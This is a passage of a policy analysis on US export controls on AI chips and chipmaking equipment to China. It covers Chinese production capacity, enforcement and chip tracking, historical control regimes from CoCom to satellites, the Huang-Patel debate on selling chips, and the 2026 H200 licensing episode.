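| Lithography | SMIC makes advanced chips with imported older machines | A Chinese machine comparable to ASML's best |
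| Etching | Chinese machines can do many of the steps | An advanced production line with no foreign tools |
| Memory | CXMT makes ordinary memory chips in large volumes | Enough high-bandwidth memory for millions of AI chips a year |
| Packaging | Huawei combines processors and memory in one package | Output on the scale of TSMC's |

Lithography is the hardest step to replace. ASML's best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a much shorter wavelength than older machines use and can print finer patterns in one pass. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built an EUV prototype in Shenzhen. It generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML needed about 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. China could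 be quicker because it knows the approach works, but a machine that makes a few good chips may still be too slow or unreliable for a factory.

China is stronger in etching, where its companies AMEC and Naura already supply many Chinese plants. But a production line needs hundreds of steps, and one missing tool can stop the whole line. The share of equipment that a country makes itself can therefore be a misleading measure of its independence.

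Imran Khalid, writing for Foreign Policy in Focus, cites a target of roughly 50 per cent self-sufficiency in chipmaking equipment by 2025, up from 13.6 per cent in 2024. That would be an extraordinary rise in one year, and Khalid does not say whether China achieved it. Khalid also reports that Huawei is building plants in Shenzhen for commercial production at the 7-nanometre level. TSMC began selling such chips in 2018, so these plants would add more to China's volume than to its technical level.

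The supply of high-bandwidth memory may determine how many AI chips Huawei can make over the next two years. CXMT, China's largest maker of the memory chips used in it, has to learn to stack and connect those chips with few defects. Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory will go into only about a sixth of Huawei's 2026 output, but this share could rise well before China is likely to have a working EUV machine. If the share does rise, Huawei's output could grow quickly, even though each chip remains far behind Nvidia's.

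More chips would not automatically give China a leading model. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* noted that Huawei's expected 2025 output was spread across many developers and tended to have many defects. Both problems make large training runs harder. Beijing could fix the first problem by giving most of the chips to one or two companies.

### Controls on equipment

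Controls on chipmaking equipment may do more to keep the gap open than controls on chips. CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) points out that chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years. Even a large smuggled shipment therefore soon matters less. If world sales of compute grow 2.5-fold a year, a shipment equal to 10 per cent of one year's sales equals only 0.6 per cent of annual sales three years later. A factory can keep making new chips throughout that time.

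Chipmaking equipment is also easier to monitor than chips. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, while ASML sells a few hundred lithography machines a year. The machines are very large, and the manufacturer's engineers usually install and maintain them.

In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) told a House subcommittee that equipment controls were America's "single most decisive leverage point" in its technology competition with China. He thought the controls had slowed Chinese chipmaking but left important gaps. The Netherlands and Japan had not fully matched US rules on advanced Chinese plants, yet both were exempt from the US rules covering foreign-made products. When an American supplier had to stop selling, a Chinese plant could sometimes buy from a Japanese or Dutch one instead.

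CNAS identifies two openings in the controls. Allied companies can still sell some Chinese firms older lithography machines that are good enough to make AI chips, and ASML and others still service machines already in China. The servicing matters a great deal because China stocked up before the rules tightened, providing about 36 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2024. CNAS adds that the version of the MATCH Act introduced in April 2026 would restrict CXMT for the first time. CXMT is the company best placed to relieve Huawei's memory shortage, and until then it had faced fewer limits than SMIC.

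Allied governments have reason to hesitate because their companies would lose Chinese customers, and each country fears a competitor will take the business. CNAS also acknowledges that it is hard for Washington to ask ASML to give up sales while letting Nvidia sell H200s. The MATCH Act would let the United States apply its own rules to allied companies if their governments did not act. This could close the gaps quickly, but those governments might then be less willing to help enforce the rules.

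### Enforcement

BIS has fewer than 600 staff to enforce all US controls on commercial and dual-use exports, including those on chips. In 2025 it had a single export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australia. Congress gave it about $235 million for 2026, up from $191 million the year before. Megaspeed alone spent roughly 20 times that 2026 budget on Nvidia hardware in under three years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says that the agency's limited resources have made a crackdown on smuggling almost impossible.

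The Chip Security Act would help by requiring companies to check where their chips are. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, who worked with colleagues to assess whether five kinds of check were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and one form of remote check passed. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the remote check.

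The remote check measures how long a signal takes to travel from a trusted server to the chip and back. Since no signal can travel faster than light, a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out China's island province of Hainan, almost 2,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network delays could explain it.

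A correct location also doesn't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or helping an intermediary with ties to China train a model. Location checks could therefore reveal smuggling but not remote access. To detect remote access, BIS would have to rely, at least for now, on data-centre operators' records of their customers.

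Chips that measure and report their own use might eventually do better. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years before enough were in use. Even if work had started in early 2026, they would not be widespread before the second half of 2031.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes from such problems that people will get around any single point of control. This is probably true, but leaky controls can still have an effect. The formula suggests that stopping half of the smuggling would have lengthened China's lag by about a month. Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on how the United States uses the extra time.

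### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Critics argue that the controls shorten their own useful life by giving China a stronger reason to build what it cannot buy. Khalid cites a CSIS assessment from May 2026 that each tightening of the rules led Beijing to invest more in its own industry. The controls also changed Chinese companies' incentives. SMIC had little reason to choose a worse Chinese machine over a better American one until it could no longer count on American suppliers, which gave it good reason to help Chinese toolmakers improve.

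Supporters reply that Beijing wanted self-reliance anyway. Its "Made in China 2025" plan, published in 2015, already aimed to build up domestic chipmaking. The state's main chip investment fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. These amounts were rising before the 2022 controls and rose faster afterwards, which fits either view. CNAS, which supports tighter controls, accepts that the existing ones have "intensified" China's efforts. It adds that continued sales of foreign equipment also help China, because Chinese engineers learn from the machines and the people who service them.

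The recent loosening offers a partial test of whether the controls are the main reason for China's push for domestic chips. If they were, Beijing should have eased that push when Washington allowed more sales, but it did not. China restricted imports of the H20 after the United States lifted its ban on the chip in July 2025. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found that the decision to allow H200 sales did not seem to change China's push. Crawford (2026), in *Where Are the Chips Now?*, relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

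This shows that lifting controls now would probably not end the drive for self-reliance. The controls may still have strengthened that drive, if Beijing learned from them that Washington could cut off supplies again at any time.

A better test would compare restricted types of equipment with similar unrestricted ones. If the controls sped up Chinese progress, domestic suppliers should have gained market share faster after 2022 in the restricted types. The comparison should start several years earlier, to show whether the trends in market share already differed. It should also measure working output, since subsidies and targets reflect only what Beijing wants. Beijing may complicate the comparison by putting extra money into whatever it expects Washington to restrict next.

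Even if we knew that the controls speed up Chinese industry, we still wouldn't know whether they help or hurt the United States over the period that matters. Suppose they cut China's compute by a factor of 2.25, as the rough estimate above implies, but raise its growth from 2.2-fold to 2.5-fold a year. China would need more than six years to reach the level it would have had without the controls. If its compute grew threefold a year, it would need less than three years. The controls could still weaken China in a war over Taiwan before 2030 if growth rose only to 2.5-fold, but they might leave it stronger by then if growth rose to threefold.

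## What did earlier controls on computers achieve?

Earlier controls on computers sometimes delayed a rival by several years, but they rarely kept its armed forces from getting the particular machines they wanted. The controls worked best against the Soviet Union, which had a weak computer industry, and worst against China in the 1990s, when ordinary computers improved so quickly that Washington had to keep raising its limits on what could be exported.

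### CoCom and Soviet computing

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and each government enforced the common lists under its own laws. A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception, which any other member could block. The early lists even included typewriters, according to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*.

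The rules for computers came to depend mainly on speed. In *Computers and the Cold War*, Cain describes how, to keep Britain engaged in CoCom, Washington let it sell its slower computers to the East while strictly controlling faster ones. In 1977 the United States also stopped the sale of a Cyber 76, one of the fastest American machines, to the Soviet weather service.

The Soviet Union fell well behind in computing. In the late 1960s it decided to copy IBM's System/360 instead of building on its own best designs. IBM began delivering the System/360 in 1965, and the first Soviet copies appeared in about 1972. Copying gave Soviet users access to a large stock of Western software, but it committed the country to staying several years behind IBM.

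CoCom probably made this lag longer, because Soviet factories could not freely buy Western chips or the equipment to make them. In 1985 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had cut the Western lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 over a decade by acquiring Western technology, much of it illegally. However, the CIA published this estimate while the Reagan administration was arguing for stricter enforcement, so the agency had a reason to emphasise the damage.

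The Soviet Union caused much of its own lag in computing. In the early 1950s the Soviet press ridiculed computers while the military secretly built them, as Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* recounts. Later, Soviet agencies competed for the few Western machines that got past the controls. Galeev and Sastry report that a truck factory, arms plants, the state tourist agency and the Olympic committee might all pursue the same IBM computer.

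Nobody has convincingly separated the two causes, and they affected each other. Cappiello (2010) argues in *Minding the Gap* that changes in Western controls during the 1960s led to changes in Soviet technology policy.

Galeev and Sastry conclude that CoCom basically worked, despite poor enforcement. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) stress that CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. Both judgements can be right, because Soviet agents could often obtain a particular computer, but having one did not enable Soviet factories to mass-produce it.

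### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

CoCom's best-known failure involved machine tools with computer controls. In 1981 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine agreed to sell the Soviet Union four huge milling machines for shaping ship propellers. The Norwegian state-owned arms maker Kongsberg supplied the computers to control them. Toshiba Machine sold four smaller machines in 1983. The eight machines cost about $28 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

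CoCom banned the sale of machine tools that could move along three or more axes independently. The larger Toshiba machines had nine, but the company told the Japanese government they had two. Kongsberg told the Norwegian government that its computers were for the simpler model. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad, where they could cut smoother propellers, which make less noise and so make submarines harder to track.

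Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody knew the true figure. The timing is also unclear, because the first two machines were in place by December 1983 but some Soviet submarines had become quieter before then. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that US officials had contradicted each other about whether the propellers improved before or after the sale. Toshiba said that a French company might have sold similar machines earlier, though it had an interest in saying so. US government sources replied that the submarines did not become "silent" until after Toshiba's sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*.

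The Toshiba sale probably helped the Soviet navy, but how much is unknown. It also suggests that exporters could evade today's controls on chipmaking equipment, even though large machines should be easier to monitor than chips. Each of the bigger Toshiba machines was two storeys high and weighed over 220 tonnes, yet false paperwork was enough to get them past export controls. The suppliers' engineers then installed and updated the control systems in Leningrad.

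### Speed limits in the 1990s

CoCom treated China more harshly than the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but more leniently in the 1980s, when Washington wanted China as a counterweight to Moscow. CoCom dissolved in 1994. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, describes its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, as much weaker because it is voluntary and has no agreed target countries. The United States could no longer count on its allies to refuse sales that it had refused.

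The United States set its limits in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters needed a licence to sell China any computer above the limit. At first, the limit was lower for military buyers than for civilian ones.

| Date of change | Civilian buyers in China (MTOPS) | Military buyers in China (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
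| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The first two rows come from GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors. The others come from The Register (2001) and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The table leaves out smaller increases between 1996 and 2000.

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. Without these increases, the rules would soon have covered ordinary office computers. In 1999, Apple boasted in advertisements that the government classed its new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as a weapon.

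Even after the limit was raised, buyers could get around it by linking many permitted computers into a cluster that worked as one much faster machine. GAO found that people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. GAO called the system of controls "ineffective" for this reason. Still, officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because users had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software did automatically.

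In Washington, the "run faster" camp wanted looser limits, arguing that foreign companies would take any sales that American ones gave up. Lower revenue, they argued, would also hurt the US military because it increasingly relied on commercial technology. Their opponents wanted to hold China back. They could point to several fast computers that American companies had exported without a licence in 1997 to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user. *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* explains that Congress responded by requiring exporters to notify the government before such sales.

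The evidence favoured supporters of controls in 1998 and their critics by 2000. GAO's 1998 testimony *Export Controls* found that countries like China could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and that US manufacturers had reported no lost sales there. The United States could still have held back faster machines then. Two years later, clusters had made the limits much less useful. GAO nevertheless criticised the government for raising the limits without properly studying the military consequences, and did so again in 2002.

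It is uncertain how much the computers that China did buy helped its military. A House investigation warned that China had bought hundreds of American supercomputers for its weapons programmes. But according to Domino Theory, an online magazine, there is only circumstantial public evidence for the well-known claim that China used such a machine to design its JH-7 fighter-bomber.

### The Intel refusal and China's own supercomputers

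The PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) built Tianhe-2 with Intel processors, and in 2013 it became the world's fastest supercomputer. China planned to use newer Intel chips to raise the machine's speed above 110 petaflops, or 110,000 trillion calculations per second, in 2015, according to Silicon UK's *US Bans Intel From Chinese Supercomputer Upgrades*.

In August 2014 the US government told Intel it would need a licence to supply chips for Chinese supercomputers, and then refused to grant one, according to eWeek's *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) blacklisted NUDT and three supercomputing centres in February 2015, in *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List*. BIS said it believed Tianhe-2 and an older machine were being used in "nuclear explosive activities".

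Sixteen months later another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place with 93 petaflops, nearly three times Tianhe-2's speed. All its processors were Chinese designs. Jack Dongarra, who helps compile the ranking, told the SC16 (2016) conference blog that China had invested heavily in its own hardware after the refusal.

But engineers need years to design a processor, so the refusal can hardly have been the main reason for TaihuLight. Its ShenWei chips belonged to a family that went back to at least 2006, according to insideHPC's *China Leads TOP500 with Home-grown Technology* (2016). An earlier generation had powered another Chinese supercomputer in 2011. Feldman concluded in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* (2016) that the refusal probably did not affect TaihuLight's schedule.

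The effect on Tianhe-2 is easier to trace. *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?* recounts how NUDT had to replace the missing Intel chips with a Chinese accelerator. The upgraded machine did not appear in the ranking until 2018, about three years later than planned. The refusal therefore delayed one important supercomputer and led NUDT to develop a substitute it might not otherwise have needed.

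In June 2026 a new Chinese machine, LineShine, took first place on the TOP500 list of supercomputers with 2,198 petaflops. It was still first in November, about 21 per cent ahead of the American El Capitan, according to People's Daily's *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026). Xinhua's *Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026) credits US sanctions with pushing Chinese engineers to redesign the whole system. Both outlets belong to the Chinese state, which wants the controls to look futile. But Dongarra also thought the controls might have encouraged Chinese investment, according to TechCentral.ie's *China reclaims top spot in supercomputer rankings with LineShine system*.

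LineShine is a real achievement in scientific computing. It also came first in a test that depends heavily on moving data to and from memory, which had been TaihuLight's main weakness. However, TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that it came fourth, at less than half of El Capitan's speed, in a test that uses less precise arithmetic and is closer to AI work. Most cloud companies do not enter their AI systems in the ranking. In Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California said that LineShine would not make the top five if they did.

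### American chips in Chinese weapons research

Blacklisting individual buyers has done little to keep American chips out of Chinese weapons research. The China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons, has been on the Entity List since 1997. The Wall Street Journal found that the academy had obtained American chips at least a dozen times since 2020, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China's nuclear weapons lab has bought US chips for years despite bans*. At least 34 of the academy's research papers over a decade mentioned using American chips, and experts connected at least seven of them to maintaining nuclear weapons.

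Despite a ban, a Chinese nuclear laboratory bought chips from resellers in China. The chips included standard Intel server processors and Nvidia graphics cards meant for gamers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nuclear Lab Uses Intel, Nvidia Chips Despite Ban*.

Other military users got round the list by buying from Chinese companies that were not on it. The Washington Post, in an article republished by the University of Colorado Boulder (2021), reported that a military supercomputer used processors from Phytium, a Chinese designer that relied on American technology. The computer was used for research on hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Phytium's business was legal until BIS blacklisted the company in 2021. NUDT used at least four other names after 2015, according to Winston & Strawn's *Five Chinese Entities Involved with Supercomputers Placed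 on Entity List*.

There is some evidence that a lack of computing power has slowed Chinese weapons research. A scientist on a hypersonic project complained that his supercomputer was only a tenth as fast as its American counterpart, according to Chen's *Chinese supercomputer 'too slow' to compete in race for hypersonic weapons*. But scientists everywhere ask for faster computers, and this shortage may have had nothing to do with export controls.

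### Satellites after 1999

Critics of export controls often cite the American rules on satellites. In the 1990s American companies launched satellites on Chinese rockets because it was cheap. After two launches failed, in 1995 and 1996, engineers from the satellite makers Hughes and Loral helped find out why. Congressional investigators concluded that this advice could also help China improve its missiles.

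Congress responded by moving commercial satellites and their parts to the munitions list, effective March 1999. American manufacturers then needed State Department approval to sell them even to close allies. Alcatel, a French company, began offering satellites with no American parts covered by the rules, and China launched one in 2007. By industry estimates, the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from over 60 per cent before the change to about 40 per cent in the mid-2000s. In 2008, a CSIS working group estimated the lost foreign sales at roughly $600 million a year.

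The rules were not the only cause of the decline. Demand for communications satellites had collapsed after the telecoms boom ended in about 2000, and European governments supported their own manufacturers. The rules did keep most Western satellites off Chinese rockets. US authorities later found that even some of the French substitutes contained controlled American parts, and the manufacturer stopped offering them.

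In 2013 Congress allowed the government to take most commercial satellites off the munitions list again, but kept the ban on exports to China. The main mistake had been making sales to allies so difficult. Today's chip controls mostly avoid that mistake, although the licence requirements for Malaysia, Brazil and other friendly countries come closer to repeating it.

### Which case do today's controls resemble?

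A control should last longer if few companies make the product, the product improves slowly, the target cannot make its own, and allies cooperate. The table compares the cases on these points.

| Case | Number of suppliers | Speed of progress | Allied agreement | Target's own industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, Cold War | Few, almost all in CoCom countries | Fast | Broad, but poorly enforced | Weak |
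| Computers, 1990s | Many, using standard parts | Very fast | Weak after 1994 | Growing |
| Intel processors, 2015 | Very few | Fast | Hardly needed | Already designing its own |
| Satellites, after 1999 | Several, some in Europe | Slow | Very little | Able to build simpler ones |
| AI chips today | Very few | Very fast | Partial | Competent designers, limited production |
| Chipmaking equipment today | Very few at the top end | Slow | Partial | Weak in lithography, stronger in etching |

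The controls on chipmaking equipment most resemble those of the Cold War. A few companies in friendly countries make the best machines, and China cannot yet build comparable lithography equipment. But China is a much stronger opponent than the Soviet Union was. Galeev and Sastry point out that it has hired engineers from ASML and TSMC, and that it can retaliate by withholding rare earths, a group of metals important in electronics. China is also a far more valuable customer, so allied governments have more to lose from controls. The Netherlands and Japan agreed to their own controls in early 2023 but did not name China as the target, as War on the Rocks notes.

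Like the computers of the 1990s, AI chips improve so quickly that any fixed limit soon covers ordinary products. The 2023 rules already covered Nvidia's best graphics card for gamers. Clusters are also a problem again, which is why the November 2026 rule counts linked data centres together.

The big difference is that in the 1990s anyone could build a cluster from standard computers sold in shops all over the world, whereas a large AI cluster needs thousands of chips that only a few companies can make. Huawei's weaker chips are scarce as well. Washington can therefore hold its limits for longer than it could in the 1990s, provided it controls the whole supply of chips, not just sales to blacklisted buyers. The 2015 case is a reason for caution, because China already had a processor family to build on then, as it does now with Huawei's Ascend chips.

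Lind and Mastanduno warn that control regimes tend to grow, which weakens enforcement and encourages allies to defect. Since 2022, the American rules have expanded from chips and equipment to high-bandwidth memory and rented computing. Each addition closed a gap, but it also gave BIS more to enforce and gave more foreign companies a reason to object.

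## Would selling chips to China protect the lead better than withholding them?

Selling chips to China would probably not protect the lead better than withholding them over the next few years. Chinese companies want more AI chips than they can get, so American chips would mostly add to Huawei's chips rather than replace them. The case for selling would be stronger if AI became militarily decisive only in the late 2030s, or if Beijing allowed Chinese companies to depend on American suppliers. Beijing did not allow this in 2026, when it kept out most of the hundreds of thousands of Nvidia H200 chips that Washington licensed for China.

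### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued for selling chips to China in *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He described AI as a five-layer cake, with energy at the bottom, chips above it and applications at the top, and wanted the United States to win every layer. In his view, the controls give up the chip layer in the world's second-largest computing market, mainly to protect the companies that make models.

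The simplest argument for selling is that revenue from China gives chip companies more to spend on their next designs, since designing a chip costs about the same whether a company sells it in one country or fifty.

Another argument for selling chips is that it would keep Chinese developers using CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Most AI developers use CUDA, and Huang said that half of the world's AI developers are in China. If Chinese developers switched to Huawei, the free models they publish might run best on Huawei chips. Countries in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia that adopted those models would then have a reason to buy Huawei's hardware too.

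The controls also keep Huawei's strongest competitor out of the Chinese market. Chinese customers with no better choice buy from Huawei, which funds its research and helps it find faults in its software. Huang said this had already accelerated China's chip industry.

Finally, America has leverage over a country that relies on its chips. Marco Macchiavelli, in *Back & Forth 5*, a debate published by CSIS, calls the controls a "self-inflicted wound" because they reduce this leverage and push China towards independence. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

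Those who make these arguments accept a somewhat stronger PLA now in return for a weaker Chinese chip industry later. Huang thought the immediate harm would be small because China already had enough compute to be dangerous. He said Anthropic had trained Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities, on "a fairly mundane amount" of computing power. China also has plenty of electricity, so it can connect more of its weaker chips. Huang preferred to manage the danger by keeping the United States ahead and by having American and Chinese researchers agree on what not to use AI for.

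### Patel's replies

Patel, who said he was undecided and playing devil's advocate, replied that there is no point at which more compute stops helping. Even if China could train a model like Mythos, he argued, running a million copies would be much more dangerous than running a thousand. He added that having more compute had helped Anthropic build a model that capable first, which gave American companies time to fix their software before others had a similar model.

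The evidence supports Huang's claim about training better than his claim about supply. Kaplan's later figure for Anthropic's training runs supports the claim that a strong model does not need an enormous number of chips. But Huang also said that Huawei had shipped millions of chips, while SemiAnalysis put its 2025 output at 805,000. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* judged that he exaggerated most about Chinese manufacturing, and added that armed forces will keep finding uses for more compute.

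Patel also thought Huang was contradicting himself, because he seemed to be saying both that Nvidia would beat Huawei if it could compete in China and that China would do just as well without Nvidia. Huang answered that buyers who can't get the better product take the one they can get. This explains why Huawei's sales are growing, but it also implies that Chinese developers would be better off with Nvidia's chips.

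They also disagreed about lock-in. Patel pointed out that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China without stopping Chinese rivals, and that Anthropic runs its models on several companies' chips. Huang said that computing platforms are much harder to replace than cars. The evidence is mixed. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei chips suggests that switching is hard. But Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu built its GLM-5 model entirely on domestic chips.

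Even complete lock-in might do little for the US military. A Chinese model that finds flaws in American software is just as dangerous if it runs on Nvidia chips. When Patel raised this, Huang agreed that it would not be good and said, "So let's not let it happen," but he did not explain how selling the chips would prevent it.

### Would American chips replace Huawei's or add to them?

Selling Nvidia's chips to China can weaken Huawei only if Chinese companies buy them instead of Huawei's. For now, Huawei's sales are limited by how many chips it can make. If a Chinese company has room and electricity for 100,000 AI chips but can get only 40,000 from Huawei, it can buy the other 60,000 from Nvidia without cancelling any of its Huawei order, so China gets more compute and Huawei loses no revenue.

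This would change once Huawei could meet most of the demand. An H200 sale might then replace a Huawei sale and leave Huawei with less money for its next chip. The Council on Foreign Relations' estimate of China's chip output suggests this is still some years away. Even then, Beijing could protect Huawei with subsidies or import limits.

The leverage argument has problems too. Navin Girishankar and Matthew Borman point out in their reply to Macchiavelli that Beijing already wanted to stop relying on American technology before the controls. If the US stopped selling chips, the ones China already has would keep working for years, so a cutoff might take effect too slowly to influence Beijing in a crisis over Taiwan. Each threat also gives China a reason to find another supplier. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction offended Chinese leaders and contributed to their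 campaign against the H20.

### The H200 episode

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The chip is less powerful than Nvidia's newest ones but better than anything Huawei could offer. Brookings reports that Jake Sullivan, the former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts" and said China's leaders couldn't believe their luck.

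The January 2026 rule limited China to half the number of chips sold in the United States, and Washington would take up to 25 per cent of the revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that independent laboratories in the United States also had to test the chips.

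By 11 May BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips in 21 licence applications. The companies had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The Pentagon has identified all four as having ties to the Chinese military. The four account for 31 per cent of the approved chips.

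On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Both governments had caused delays. Nvidia said that American licensing took more than half a year, while Beijing was deciding how many chips to let in.

ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries of Nvidia H200 chips in August (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). But Beijing required companies to keep most of their licensed chips outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Many of the chips went to Hong Kong, which did not have enough power to run them.

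By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters' sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prioritize Chinese chips for running models.

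On 17 November Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing's limits could explain the halt, and so could political pressure, since Huang had resigned the week before and Washington was investigating Megaspeed.

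If Nvidia charged about $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for 80,000 chips. It can't have paid for most of the stockpile in Hong Kong, because 600,000 chips would then have cost only $4,000 each. The gap may exist because Nvidia or a middleman still owned those chips, because Nvidia recorded the sales elsewhere, or because the reported number of chips is too high.

The table shows the estimated effect of adding various numbers of chips to the 1.16 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, assuming that effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

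| Chips added | Increase in Chinese-owned compute | Reduction in China's lag |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 (rough estimate of sales) | 7% | 9 days |
| 600,000 (reported stockpile in Hong Kong) | 52% | 1.8 months |
| 879,868 (licensed by May) | 76% | 2.5 months |
| 3.4 million (requested) | 293% | 6 months |

These figures probably overstate the effect, because China's compute kept growing in 2026 and the starting total leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Still, the licensed chips could have cancelled more than half of the roughly four-month delay that the controls seem to have caused for Chinese developers.

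### Whose predictions came true?

Huang was right that Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. AsiaOne reports that the unofficial price of a server with eight H200s had tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan by the end of October. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered over 3 million units of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that did not breach US limits. But the high server prices seem inconsistent with Huang's claim that China already has plenty of compute.

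The hope that sales would make China dependent on American chips fared worse. Beijing tried to allow American chips for training, where Huawei is weakest, and reserve the rest of the market for Chinese suppliers. If it can enforce that division, China gets the most useful American chips while Huawei keeps its protected market. Huang could reply that the earlier bans led Beijing to distrust American supplies and that a lasting offer with fewer conditions might have worked better, and this episode cannot rule that out.

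Supporters of withholding chips were right that China would pursue self-reliance even when Washington loosened its rules, and that licences would go to companies with military ties. But Chinese AI did not get the sudden boost that some of them feared. Nextgov reports that Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in January that China would probably overtake the United States if Nvidia sold its chips there freely. That prediction remains untested because Beijing itself kept many of the chips out.

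Beijing could change its mind. If Huawei ran short of memory or Chinese models fell further behind, Chinese officials might release the chips in Hong Kong within weeks. A US policy that relies on China to refuse chips therefore lets China decide when to start accepting them.

### Has losing sales to China slowed American research?

Nvidia's annual reports show how quickly the rest of its business grew. Its financial years end in January.

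| Financial year | Revenue | Share from China and Hong Kong | Research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $26.9 billion | 26% | $5.3 billion |
| 2023 | $27.0 billion | 21% | $7.3 billion |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | 13% | $12.9 billion |
| 2026 | About $216 billion | – | Over $18 billion |

Nvidia's research spending more than doubled in three years while China's share of its sales shrank. The company did not seem short of money for research, since it spent $33.7 billion buying back shares in its 2025 financial year, more than two and a half times its research budget.

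The controls still cost Nvidia money. It wrote off $4.5 billion after the April 2025 ban on the H20, a chip it could not easily sell elsewhere. Huang has estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. If Nvidia had earned that much extra and spent 9 per cent of it on research, roughly its recent share, its research budget would have grown by $4.5 billion, or about a quarter. But Nvidia was struggling to get enough manufacturing capacity and memory, so some of the chips sold to China would have been diverted from American buyers, and the extra revenue would have been smaller.

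Other companies are more exposed. Macchiavelli and three co-authors found in 2024 that American suppliers lost revenue, profits and stock-market value after Washington restricted sales to their Chinese customers, and could not easily find other buyers. Most of the restrictions in the study came before the AI boom, which gave Nvidia plenty of new customers but did less for many other firms. Chipmaking equipment makers probably have the most to lose, since China accounted for roughly 40 per cent of sales at Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in 2024.

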